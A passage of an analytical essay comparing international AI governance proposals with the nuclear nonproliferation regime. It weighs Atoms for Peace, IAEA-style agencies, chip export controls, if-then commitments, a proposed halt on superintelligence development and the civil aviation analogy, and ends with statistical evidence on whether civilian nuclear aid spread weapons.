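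Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also began by proposing international bodies. He told the Guardian that he wanted to start with a scientific panel like the one that assesses climate change, and that he hoped for an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. By February 2025 he was less hopeful, saying in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. His July 2026 plan starts with an industry-funded body answerable to the US government, which would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis calls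 this a starting point for shared international standards, though ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why China would heed an American body. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency modeled on the US aviation regulator, as The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports, and joined Hassabis in calling for a US-led coalition.

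Belfield follows the nuclear institutions most closely. He proposes an International AI Agency with a double mandate taken from the IAEA's statute: to increase AI's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI unsafely. A Secure Chips Agreement, his counterpart to the NPT, would support the agency. The NPT's Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. Members of Belfield's agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had not met the agency's standards. A country that later complied could start buying again.

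Belfield thinks this would give the agency lasting leverage because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a country cut off from them would soon fall behind. The restriction would also be narrow. He and his co-authors estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips is of this kind. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain also have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control.

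Belfield's argument assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever-larger training runs, and he accepts that the argument would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed that. The recent shift toward gains made after the main training run only partly weakens it, since running models at scale still takes advanced chips. Belfield also expects the agency to consist of US allies, probably without China. It could then discipline countries that import American-designed chips, such as the United Arab Emirates, but would have little leverage over China, the most important rival.

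Klein and Patrick focus more on the terms of access, comparing two ways of sharing AI with poorer countries. One follows Gavi, the partnership that helps such countries buy vaccines and lets their health ministries run the programs. The other follows Article IV of the NPT, which ties access to peaceful nuclear technology to restraint and inspection. Because AI can be destabilizing in a way that vaccines cannot, they expect donors to require some conditions, such as meeting safety standards and refraining from certain uses. They expect these conditions to be looser than the nuclear ones, because AI's link to a catastrophic weapon is less clear.

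They argue that the nuclear conditions worked because the superpowers had an understanding, which left buyers with no other supplier. This overstates the sellers' unity, given the early competition from Canada and Britain. But they are right to worry that if Western governments set strict conditions for AI, countries may turn to China, which presents its aid as free of political strings. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose a public-private partnership to widen access to advanced AI, but they consider it more speculative that such access would draw states into a system of controls.

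Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a version called NPT+ that relies on the great powers. A few states would keep the most advanced AI to themselves, agree on norms for using it, and compensate everyone else with economic benefits, perhaps including hosted access. They think only this multilateral approach to a powerful military technology has a strong historical precedent. Great powers find it easier to accept than limits on themselves because it protects their position. It also requires less intrusive monitoring, since tracking goods across borders is easier than inspecting a rival's laboratories.

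The drawback is a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The great powers may also undermine their own system by letting friendly states break the rules or by giving in to companies that want to sell to excluded countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the outcome depends on several unknowns, including whether countries can enjoy the benefits without receiving the dangerous technology or its inputs. Another is whether AI will produce weapons against which there is no defense, which would make it imperative to keep AI in few hands.

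They also ask whether the temptation to take risks will level off. With nuclear weapons it eventually did, once the superpowers could each survive a first strike and retaliate. More warheads then added little, and the superpowers could agree to limit them. If each advance in AI continues to reward whoever takes the next risk, a small club of powers could still cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, therefore proposes a stricter trade, in which countries would keep today's safe AI applications but halt dangerous advances until they could proceed safely. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to choose between NPT+, verified limits on all states, and an international monopoly like the one American planners considered in 1946.

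### Agreement without a Hiroshima

Several critics in Hatz's review object that the nuclear bargain depended on agreement about the danger. The destruction of Hiroshima showed every government what the danger was, but governments and scientists still disagree about how dangerous AI is or will become. Without that agreement, countries have less reason to admit inspectors or give up a lead in AI.

Belfield replies that the major states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. He concedes that there is no scientific consensus on the risks of future models, but thinks testing can help create one. Government institutes can measure, for example, how much a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and share the results. States could start with common tests and add inspections later. The IAEA's safeguards also expanded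 gradually. At first they covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the agency's model agreement for comprehensive inspections dates from the early 1970s.

This answers part of the objection, since tests can show what a model is able to do without waiting for a disaster. But the nuclear history suggests that governments can agree about a danger and still disagree about what to do. In 1946 both superpowers knew what an atomic bomb could do, and their negotiations still failed. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation that Moscow saw the American plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both stood to gain from limiting the bomb's spread. Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement both depend on an American and allied advantage, so China could raise the same complaint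 against them that Moscow raised against the American plan.

Belfield's gradual approach also carries a risk. American reactor exports began well over a decade before the IAEA had a template for comprehensive inspections. The agency could still inspect reactors that were already running, but governments that shared model weights before settling the controls could not get them back.

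## The case that Atoms for Peace is a warning

Critics of Atoms for Peace argue that inspections came too late, and that the rules let countries get too close to a bomb even when everyone obeyed them. The second argument took shape in the mid-1970s, after India's test. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist known for his studies of surprise attack at the RAND Corporation, made it in "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", an essay in the winter 1976–77 issue of *Foreign Policy*. Victor Gilinsky, then a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, made a similar argument in a speech at MIT that *Technology Review* reprinted in February 1977.

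### Close to a bomb without breaking a rule

The argument has four premises:

1. Civilian and military nuclear programs need many of the same people, machines and materials, so civilian aid supplies part of what a bomb requires.
2. The rules forbid making a bomb, but they allow a country to own separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for peaceful purposes.
3. A government can sincerely promise not to make a bomb and later change its mind.
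4. Once it has the material, it may be able to finish the work before other governments can find out and respond.

With foreign help, a government can therefore come within weeks or days of a bomb without breaking any promise it has made. *Findings on Plutonium* (Edwards, 1998) quotes Gilinsky as saying that "a country can come arbitrarily close to going nuclear" with American materials without violating any agreement.

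Wohlstetter gave figures for this aid. By 1974 the United States had trained 1,100 Indian nuclear physicists and engineers. Between mid-1968 and spring 1976 it sent Japan 697 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 104 kilograms of separated plutonium for research, and it sent West Germany 2,710 kilograms of the uranium and 349 kilograms of the plutonium. It was plainly no longer keeping to the 20% enrichment ceiling of the 1950s. Neither Japan nor Germany has built a bomb, and the argument doesn't depend on either having wanted one.

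He compared countries in this position with the United States in the spring of 1947, when the world regarded it as the only nuclear power. Its plutonium bombs were stored in crates, unassembled. A skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one, and the United States had no skilled teams. A country with separated plutonium and the other parts ready could be closer to exploding a bomb than the United States was then.

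Wohlstetter thought diversion, the focus of most discussion of safeguards, mattered much less than the chance to pile up material legally and decide later what to do with it. Some exporters read the NPT's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy as covering reprocessing. *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation* (Lewis, 2009) quotes him mocking this as a right to "Life, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Plutonium". The civilian route was also easier politically. A government with an open weapons program would lose loans, technical help and trade, while a power reactor attracted them. And once the government had paid for the reactor, getting bomb material from it cost little more.

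Gilinsky blamed an early assumption that building nuclear weapons required a long, costly program, and that nobody could quickly turn even separated plutonium into a military explosive. If that were true, inspectors would have plenty of time to raise the alarm. *Plutonium, proliferation, and the price of reprocessing*, in *Foreign Affairs*, likewise attributes the later reversal of US policy to a gradual acknowledgment that inspection would not work for plutonium stockpiles as it had for low-enriched fuel. Some officials saw the danger much earlier. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* recounts that in September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, warned a State Department adviser that without effective international controls, "even a country like India" would go into the weapons business once it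 was producing plutonium.

The argument is about countries' ability to build a bomb, which Wohlstetter knew was a poor guide to whether they would. Around 1960, forecasters expected ten or more new nuclear powers within about five years, but that did not happen. He thought they had wrongly assumed that every country able to build the bomb would do so, and had neglected alliances, costs and political will. But he added that a country a few days from a bomb needs a much smaller push to build one than a country years away. His worst case also assumed that plutonium fuel would become routine. It has not, partly because uranium is cheap and perhaps also because governments took the warning seriously. In 1976 President Gerald Ford urged that nuclear power go ahead without reprocessing until the world could control the risks.

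In *Atoms for Peace*, Leonard Weiss (2003), a former Senate aide who worked on nonproliferation, writes that the jury has long been in on whether the program accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons, "and the answer is yes." Political scientists, including Matthew Fuhrmann and Nicholas Miller, have since tested the link between civilian programs and weapons using data from many countries, with conflicting results.

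Gilinsky (2011), in *Nuclear Power and Weapons*, argues that opportunity matters more than history. A government that means to cheat will want to have bombs as soon as possible after others might discover its program. It will take its material from wherever it is easiest to get, which may well be the civilian sector. Even a stock of ordinary reactor fuel would help. Gilinsky says that starting from it can reduce the enrichment work by as much as a factor of five, while Holdren's figures give a factor of about three and a half.

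### Where to draw the line for AI

The warning for AI is that a country could accept it for peaceful uses, perhaps in good faith, and end up with nearly everything it needs for dangerous ones. In a series of blog posts on Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author conclude that the program accelerated proliferation in some cases, and see three obstacles to a similar bargain for AI.

AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. Nuclear suppliers could specify what they were withholding by enrichment level or type of plant. Nobody can yet say at what point a general-purpose model becomes too dangerous to share, and it is very hard to verify that an advanced model is safe. The nuclear precedent is discouraging because the United States had a measurable threshold and still sent more than three tonnes of highly enriched uranium to just two customers.

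Competition also weakens commitments, because countries and developers racing each other have strong reasons to put speed first, and others will doubt their promises to put safety first. Whoever leads is also less likely to use that lead to reduce risk. Something similar happened with nuclear exports. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials did not strictly enforce their own conditions, and other suppliers set looser ones.

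Restricting access to advanced chips, the remedy O'Keefe and Belfield favor, could deepen the division between rival blocs and perhaps provoke an AI arms race.

Hatz and her co-author would rather aim controls at dangerous capabilities than at hardware, for example through if-then commitments. The parties agree in advance on which capabilities would be too dangerous without further precautions, and on how to test for them. One such capability might be giving a novice reliable help with a biological weapon. Development continues as long as the tests find nothing. If a model crosses the threshold, the agreed limits apply, which could mean tighter security for its weights or a halt to further training. The threshold works roughly as an enrichment level does for uranium. Governments may also find such a commitment easier to accept than a general limit, since it places little burden on them until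 the danger appears, and countries outside a chip-exporting alliance can join.

But an if-then commitment is still a promise that becomes hard to keep just when it takes effect, as the nuclear pledges did. By the time a model fails a test, its developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The model also already exists, so someone could steal it. And a test can miss an ability that fine-tuning later brings out.

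### Denial, or a halt

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on denying access to dangerous technology, whereas Eisenhower offered access in exchange for commitments to peaceful use. As Hatz describes it, the strategy combines deterrence between rival powers, measures to make the United States more competitive in AI, and nonproliferation, which here means keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors by securing chips, protecting model weights, and creating technical barriers to misuse.

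Denying access makes sense when suppliers have already identified the adversary, such as a terrorist group. Wohlstetter was at least as worried about governments that had not yet decided they wanted a bomb. India would not have been on a list of rogue actors in the 1950s, when Washington was eager to help it.

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would restrict everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and they fear that superintelligence built with current methods could lead to human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop development in that direction worldwide. It would permit a good deal of other AI:

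- People could go on using existing models, with large groups of chips in monitored facilities.
- Developers could train new models with up to 10^22 operations without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 they would need approval and monitoring, and could use only approved methods.
- Work on specialized applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue.
- Owners could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.

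Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, two open-weight models released in 2025 exceeded this limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many.

The agreement would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, because a limit on computing alone would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 27 times as many operations today.

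They reject waiting for a warning sign, which if-then commitments depend on, because no method reliably predicts when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train its successors, which would require more invasive measures.

Like the 1946 plan, the agreement forbids an operation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge why anyone wanted a large training run. But countries would keep their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could therefore break the agreement and move quickly toward superintelligence, whereas if the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI, and rely on monitoring, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a project.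 Wohlstetter objected to much the same compromise over plutonium.

The halt could last for decades. One possible condition for ending it is years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would mean giving up useful advances and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

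### If Washington had refused

An Arms Control Association article calls Weiss's verdict on Atoms for Peace "correct but somewhat incomplete". It agrees that India and Pakistan would have found it much harder to get the bomb without Atoms for Peace. But a country that Washington turned away could have gone to another supplier, perhaps on looser terms, or built its own plants, and the result might have been more programs closed to inspectors. The article credits the IAEA, safeguards and the norm against acquiring the bomb, all products of Atoms for Peace, with helping to detect and stop military diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

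Some people who shared the critics' fears doubted that giving up nuclear power would stop the spread of weapons. The Ford/Mitre report, a 1977 study of US nuclear policy that Edwards excerpts, called this spread by far the most serious danger of nuclear power. The report would have been prepared to recommend ending nuclear power in the United States if this would have prevented further proliferation, but it pointed out that a country can pursue weapons directly, without a power program.

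Wohlstetter answered that even if nuclear weapons were bound to spread, it would be better if they spread later and less widely. If a country needs twenty years to build a bomb, its government has that long to change its mind.

The prospect of independent programs is a good reason not to refuse all sharing, but it doesn't justify the terms on which the United States shared. Its export policy ordinarily required recipients to send used fuel to American plants for reprocessing. If the United States had strictly enforced this rule, recipients could have run reactors without building up their own plutonium. The critics of the 1970s were most concerned about separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium and the plants that make them. Supporters of the industry replied that withholding reprocessing plants was pointless, because a country with reactors could quickly build a small secret one. Gilinsky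 points out that if the supporters were right, ordinary reactors were not safe to export either.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

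## The case that AI is too different, and the case that nuclear power is still the nearest comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study how technology changes military power, dispute the assumption, shared by admirers and critics of Atoms for Peace, that its history has something to teach about AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, has no input that suppliers can withhold, and grows in value by degrees, whereas a country's first atomic bomb changes its standing at once. Some of these differences are much smaller when AI is compared with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons.

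### Uses, inputs and thresholds

Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and Horowitz and Kahn add that nobody can discuss it for long without discussing bombs. AI, by contrast, has applications across the economy, and anyone can download and modify many advanced models. A model might help someone make a weapon, but so might training more physics PhDs, and governments don't regulate advanced degrees as they regulate arms. In mid-2025, Horowitz and Kahn thought it was still uncertain whether AI's ability to help unskilled people with weapons of mass destruction was real or hypothetical.

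Belfield avoids part of this objection by limiting his nuclear-style institutions to frontier AI, which he expects to involve only five to ten of the biggest companies. But frontier models are also general-purpose products, so a regulator that held one back because of what it could do in a biology laboratory would also keep it from programmers and accountants. The comparison with physics PhDs is weaker, because a university takes years to train one physicist, while a developer can offer a new skill to millions of customers in a day.

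Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", which sells to countries that want electricity and refuses those that want bombs. A cartel works only if outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn think nothing in AI meets that condition. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, and export controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop their own. Better algorithms also let a country do more with the chips it already has.

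Belfield replies that training frontier models is too large an undertaking to hide and too expensive for almost anyone to attempt. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. In 2024 he thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. The data center for such a run would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. It would draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large reactors, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

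Uranium ore is about as common as tin, so Horowitz and Kahn also overstate the natural scarcity of nuclear materials when they write that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Suppliers could instead withhold enrichment and reprocessing plants, which, like chip factories, consist of machinery and know-how. Those controls were also evaded. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that North Korea built up its nuclear capacity partly through illegal networks. In both fields, withholding the machinery delays the spread of the technology.

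The larger difference is in how the technology spreads once someone has built it. Publishing a model's weights comes close to giving everyone the model, whereas building a centrifuge plant doesn't give other countries one. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observed that many models just one generation behind the cutting edge were free to download. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if such models are good enough for most business, crime and core military work, states will have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that the atomic bomb, a centralized and enormously expensive national project, resembles the building of the largest models but is a poor guide to the spread of cheap ones.

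The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sastry and colleagues expect that when only a few rich developers have an AI ability at first, others will gain it slowly, and they want governments to use the delay to prepare. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that export controls give a country a window of time. The two sides differ over how much a government should rely on that time.

Their third difference is that nuclear weapons have a threshold. Even an old, crude one transforms a country's position, which is why Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. An old AI model is more like an old aircraft carrier, useful but worth less than a new one. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

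The threshold they describe applies to nuclear weapons. Civilian nuclear capacity also grows by degrees, and Wohlstetter's complaint was that a country could move from years away from a weapon to days away without crossing any line. The objection to the comparison with Atoms for Peace is therefore fairly weak, but it matters more to anyone drafting a treaty. The NPT could sort states by whether they had exploded a device before 1967, whereas an AI treaty would need a numerical threshold, such as an amount of training computation, that would have to be revised repeatedly as algorithms improved.

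### Restriction or resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both the nuclear analogy and the policy of nonproliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "nonproliferation" to mean any attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licenses for developers and bans on open-weight models. They consider such policies very hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, the cost keeps falling, and malicious developers can ignore licensing rules. Governments would need increasingly intrusive measures to keep the restrictions working.

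Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restriction creates its own dangers. With fewer developers, more of the economy would depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one would expose everyone who used it. A policy that relies on keeping AI in few hands also fails badly if someone steals the weights. They would rather make society resilient by strengthening defenses where attacks arrive. A request for a persuasive email often gives no sign of whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can filter out the fraudulent message. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their software.

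This argument is convincing for fraud and for much of cybersecurity, where defenders face many small attacks and can learn from each. It is less convincing where one successful attack could kill a great many people, or where the defense takes years to build. In those cases delay is useful even if it can't last, and Sastry and colleagues recommend using it to build the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want. Some of the disagreement comes from different expectations of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that restriction would appeal to someone who expected superintelligence, but they don't think that is the right way to picture AI.

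### Where peaceful use ends

Klyman and Piliero think the most important difference is that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, which they say have no peaceful purpose. AI has no comparable "mode" that separates a safe system from a harmful one.

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a University of Vienna historian who has written a history of the IAEA, thinks this gets the nuclear past wrong. She argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises have been disputes over where the line was. Governments worked out the thresholds through long political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof. The record supports her. Reprocessing does have a civilian purpose,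 Article IV of the NPT doesn't exclude it, and the United States still treats enrichment differently in Iran and in South Korea.

Röhrlich also doubts the story that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced the world's leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they couldn't stop the spread, and governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority. The future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to governments then as the future of AI does now.

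Her argument shows that the lack of an agreed line in AI today doesn't prove governments can't agree on one. But the nuclear negotiators could at least measure enrichment, while negotiators on AI would first have to agree on what to test for, and then on whether the test was reliable.

### Civil aviation as a model

Several critics of the nuclear comparison prefer civil aviation. Horowitz and Kahn list the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, among the models they favor. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime like aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. The newsletter Regroup Playbook made the fullest case for the aviation comparison at about the same time.

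ICAO grew out of a conference in Chicago in late 1944. The United States had a large lead in aircraft production and wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never fully settled the matter, and governments have since arranged landing rights largely through bilateral deals. The conference's technical subcommittees did agree on common standards for weather reporting, air traffic control and pilot licensing. ICAO now maintains 19 annexes of standards, which national regulators put into practice and enforce.

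Regroup Playbook suggests dividing AI policy in the same way. All countries would work on common technical and safety standards, and leave export controls and access to computing power to bilateral deals and small coalitions. AI developers could also copy aviation's reporting system, in which pilots, airlines and manufacturers disclose near misses without fear that a court will use the disclosure against them.

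Aviation is a good model for accidents, because everyone involved wants the same result. Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and a delegate at Chicago, joked that "everybody is against bad weather." But someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers does not want the same result as the model's developer. Aviation also learned through accidents, as Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation acknowledges in The Straits Times, though he urges the AI industry not to wait for a catastrophe before building its safety system. The Chicago approach sets aside the question of who may have the technology, which was the main subject of the nuclear bargain.

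In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Gabriel Accascina (2026) describes what can happen when governments leave that question to bilateral arrangements. He writes that in the summer of 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off all access to Anthropic's most capable model. Two weeks later it allowed the model's release to roughly 100 institutions, all of them American. Other countries had no part in either decision. British and American institutes already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. His precedent is the IAEA, whose staff work inside the facilities that handle nuclear material.

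Governments could use both models, aviation for accidents and the IAEA for misuse and access. Hatz goes further and argues that a precedent doesn't have to fit well to be useful. She reviewed 43 works and found that writers often use the nuclear case in ways that don't depend on close similarity. Some use nuclear deterrence theory to describe more exactly how rivalry over AI would differ. Others look for failures. Toby Ord, for example, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that a leading AI developer could not put off safety research until the last moment, because its key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. Hatz also considers it a lesson to find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

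Horowitz and Kahn could accept most of this, since they argue against institutions built on the nuclear model. They also worry that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical measures. Hatz answers that policymakers already use the analogy, so scholars should examine it. But she warns against overconfidence, because the nuclear age happened only once and nobody can rerun it under different policies.

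### Nuclear power as the nearest precedent

Critics often say that governments developed nuclear technology while companies are developing AI. Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) put this difference first. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and two by governments. The contrast is stark for bombs, but it faded early for reactors as American companies began selling them abroad in the 1950s.

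The argument for nuclear power as the nearest precedent is that governments wanted to keep and expand the industry while restraining its dangerous use. The rules had to work while companies went on selling reactors and fuel, and restraint in AI would have to work alongside commerce in the same way. Many weapons treaties, by contrast, ban or limit objects with few civilian uses. A government that scraps a class of missiles gives up military power, but it doesn't close an industry that its citizens depend on.

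Sastry and colleagues regard the nuclear regime as a "proof of concept" for governing a highly sought-after dual-use technology worldwide, citing the large amount of nuclear power produced safely and the absence of any nuclear terrorism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the IAEA as "one of the clearest historical analogues" for advanced AI, because both technologies are potentially very dangerous and very beneficial. Belfield finds the comparison with nuclear energy more appealing because frontier training is so physical, scarce and costly, and he hopes for a similarly successful international regime. The claim that civilian nuclear power is the nearest precedent is an inference from these separate points and the history of arms control, and should not be attributed to any one of these writers.

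The chemical industry is the strongest rival to nuclear power as a comparison for AI. It too sells valuable products, some of which could go into weapons, and Belfield notes that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out rigorous inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* groups the Chemical Weapons Convention with the NPT as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. The nuclear case is closer because powerful governments badly wanted the dangerous capability as well as the industry. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier subjects of arms control, rates the strategic value of chemical and biological weapons as limited, that of nuclear technology as high, and that of AI as extreme. However, it lists the value of nuclear technology as purely military, which leaves out the civilian industry that makes the precedent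 interesting.

Even if nuclear power is the nearest comparison, it falls short because reactor fuel is easier to separate from weapons material than a model's useful skills are from its dangerous ones. A nuclear supplier could keep the enrichment plant at home and take back the spent fuel, but an AI customer buys the skill itself. How far developers can remove the danger from that skill is a technical question that can't be settled by analogy.

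*The Tragedy of Productivity* goes too far in concluding that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible", because governments can forbid one use of a tool while permitting others. Klyman and Piliero cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to use cyber operations to steal intellectual property, which left both countries' cyber capabilities intact. Such a pledge is weaker protection than a country's lack of an enrichment plant, since a government can break a pledge whenever it likes.

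AI companies also have a stronger commercial incentive to spread dangerous capabilities than reactor companies did. A reactor company could profit without selling anyone the means to separate plutonium. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that states guard their nuclear weapons with their armed forces, while the business model of AI relies on rapid, widespread distribution. Developers have made some exceptions by delaying a release or limiting early access to trusted users.

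### The questions of fact

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and makes the choice of model depend on how AI develops. If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes large resources to acquire and use, and runs on physical assets that governments can monitor, it may suit an international structure like the nuclear one. If it poses great risks but is widely accessible, genetic engineering may be the better guide. Much of the dispute over analogies is therefore a dispute about facts:

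- **Did civilian nuclear programs spread the bomb?** Weiss is certain that Atoms for Peace sped it up. If most of the countries it helped were no likelier to seek weapons, sharing AI looks less reckless.
- **Will the best models go on needing hardware that only a few suppliers can provide?** Belfield's and O'Keefe's plans depend on it. Horowitz and Kahn expect the suppliers' advantage to erode.
- **How far behind the frontier are the models that anyone can download, and how much harm can they do?** A short gap would make it pointless to restrict only the leaders.
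- **Can developers remove or block dangerous skills without spoiling useful ones?** Klyman and Piliero think the safeguards come off too easily.
- **Will countries settle for a service that a foreign supplier can cut off?** India was already reluctant to depend on American fuel in 1957.
- **Can one agency promote a technology and police it?** Belfield would give his AI agency both jobs, as the IAEA has.
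- **Can inspectors detect a violation while there is still time to act?** Gilinsky thought they could not in the case of separated plutonium. Copied weights leave nothing missing from the store.
- **Do rival suppliers hold to common conditions when a sale is at stake?** A country that Washington refuses may be able to buy from China.
- **Does commercial value weaken restraint, or give governments something to trade for it?** Eisenhower's offer assumed that access was worth a promise. The more a technology earns, the more a supplier loses by withholding it.
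- **Can defenses improve as fast as capabilities spread?** Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative to restriction depends on the answer, and it may differ between software and biology.

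## Did civilian nuclear programs spread the bomb?

Many countries took civilian nuclear help similar to what India and Pakistan received and never tried to build a bomb, so those two cases alone can't show whether Atoms for Peace was reckless. Two political scientists have statistically compared countries that tried to build a bomb with countries that didn't. One found that civilian help makes a country more likely to seek the bomb and to get it. The other found that a nuclear power program makes no clear difference to either. Both may be right, because the first counted civilian help and the second counted power programs.

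### Counting agreements

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used data from 1950 to 2000 on more than 2,000 agreements between countries to share nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries that received this help were more likely to start a weapons program and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor.

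In his account, aid changes what a country wants as well as what it can do. It creates a corps of nuclear scientists and an agency that employs them, which makes a weapons program look more feasible to a government that later feels threatened. People who have learned to handle radioactive materials, make fuel and run a reactor also know part of what it takes to build a bomb.

Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), gives the size of the effect in an earlier version of the analysis. He counted the agreements each country had received up to each year, then estimated how that total changed the chance that a country without a weapons program would start one and the chance that a country would acquire its first bomb. He controlled for income, industrial capacity, military disputes, lasting rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and trade.

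Fuhrmann estimated that each additional agreement raised the chance of starting a weapons program by 11% or 12%, depending on which of two published lists of program dates he used, and the chance of getting a bomb by 12% or 8%. These are proportional increases in a chance that is normally well under 1% a year, but they accumulate. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, the year one of the lists gives for the start of its weapons program. Fuhrmann puts the increase in its risk over that decade at 88%, which is eight times 11%. But the increases compound in the kind of model he used, so the figure should be about 130%.

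Other factors mattered more than a single agreement. A country with a lasting rival was roughly nine times as likely to start a weapons program as a similar country without one, and an industrialized country was about four times as likely as one without much industry.

The evidence is more limited than the figure of 2,000 agreements suggests, because each list has only about 14 countries starting a program after 1950. The lists also disagree on some start dates, with one giving 1973 for Iraq and the other 1982. Several of Fuhrmann's estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. His total also counts all agreements equally, whether they provide for training or for a reactor.

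Countries may also sign agreements because they already want a bomb. Fuhrmann's own results show that countries pursuing nuclear weapons are more likely to receive nuclear technology. He tried to account for this by estimating both directions of influence at once, and agreements still had a significant effect on the pursuit of weapons. His test works only if the factors he used to predict agreements have no separate influence on the decision to build a bomb. That is plausible for one factor, the price of oil, but doubtful for another, the nuclear resources a country already has.

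### Counting power reactors

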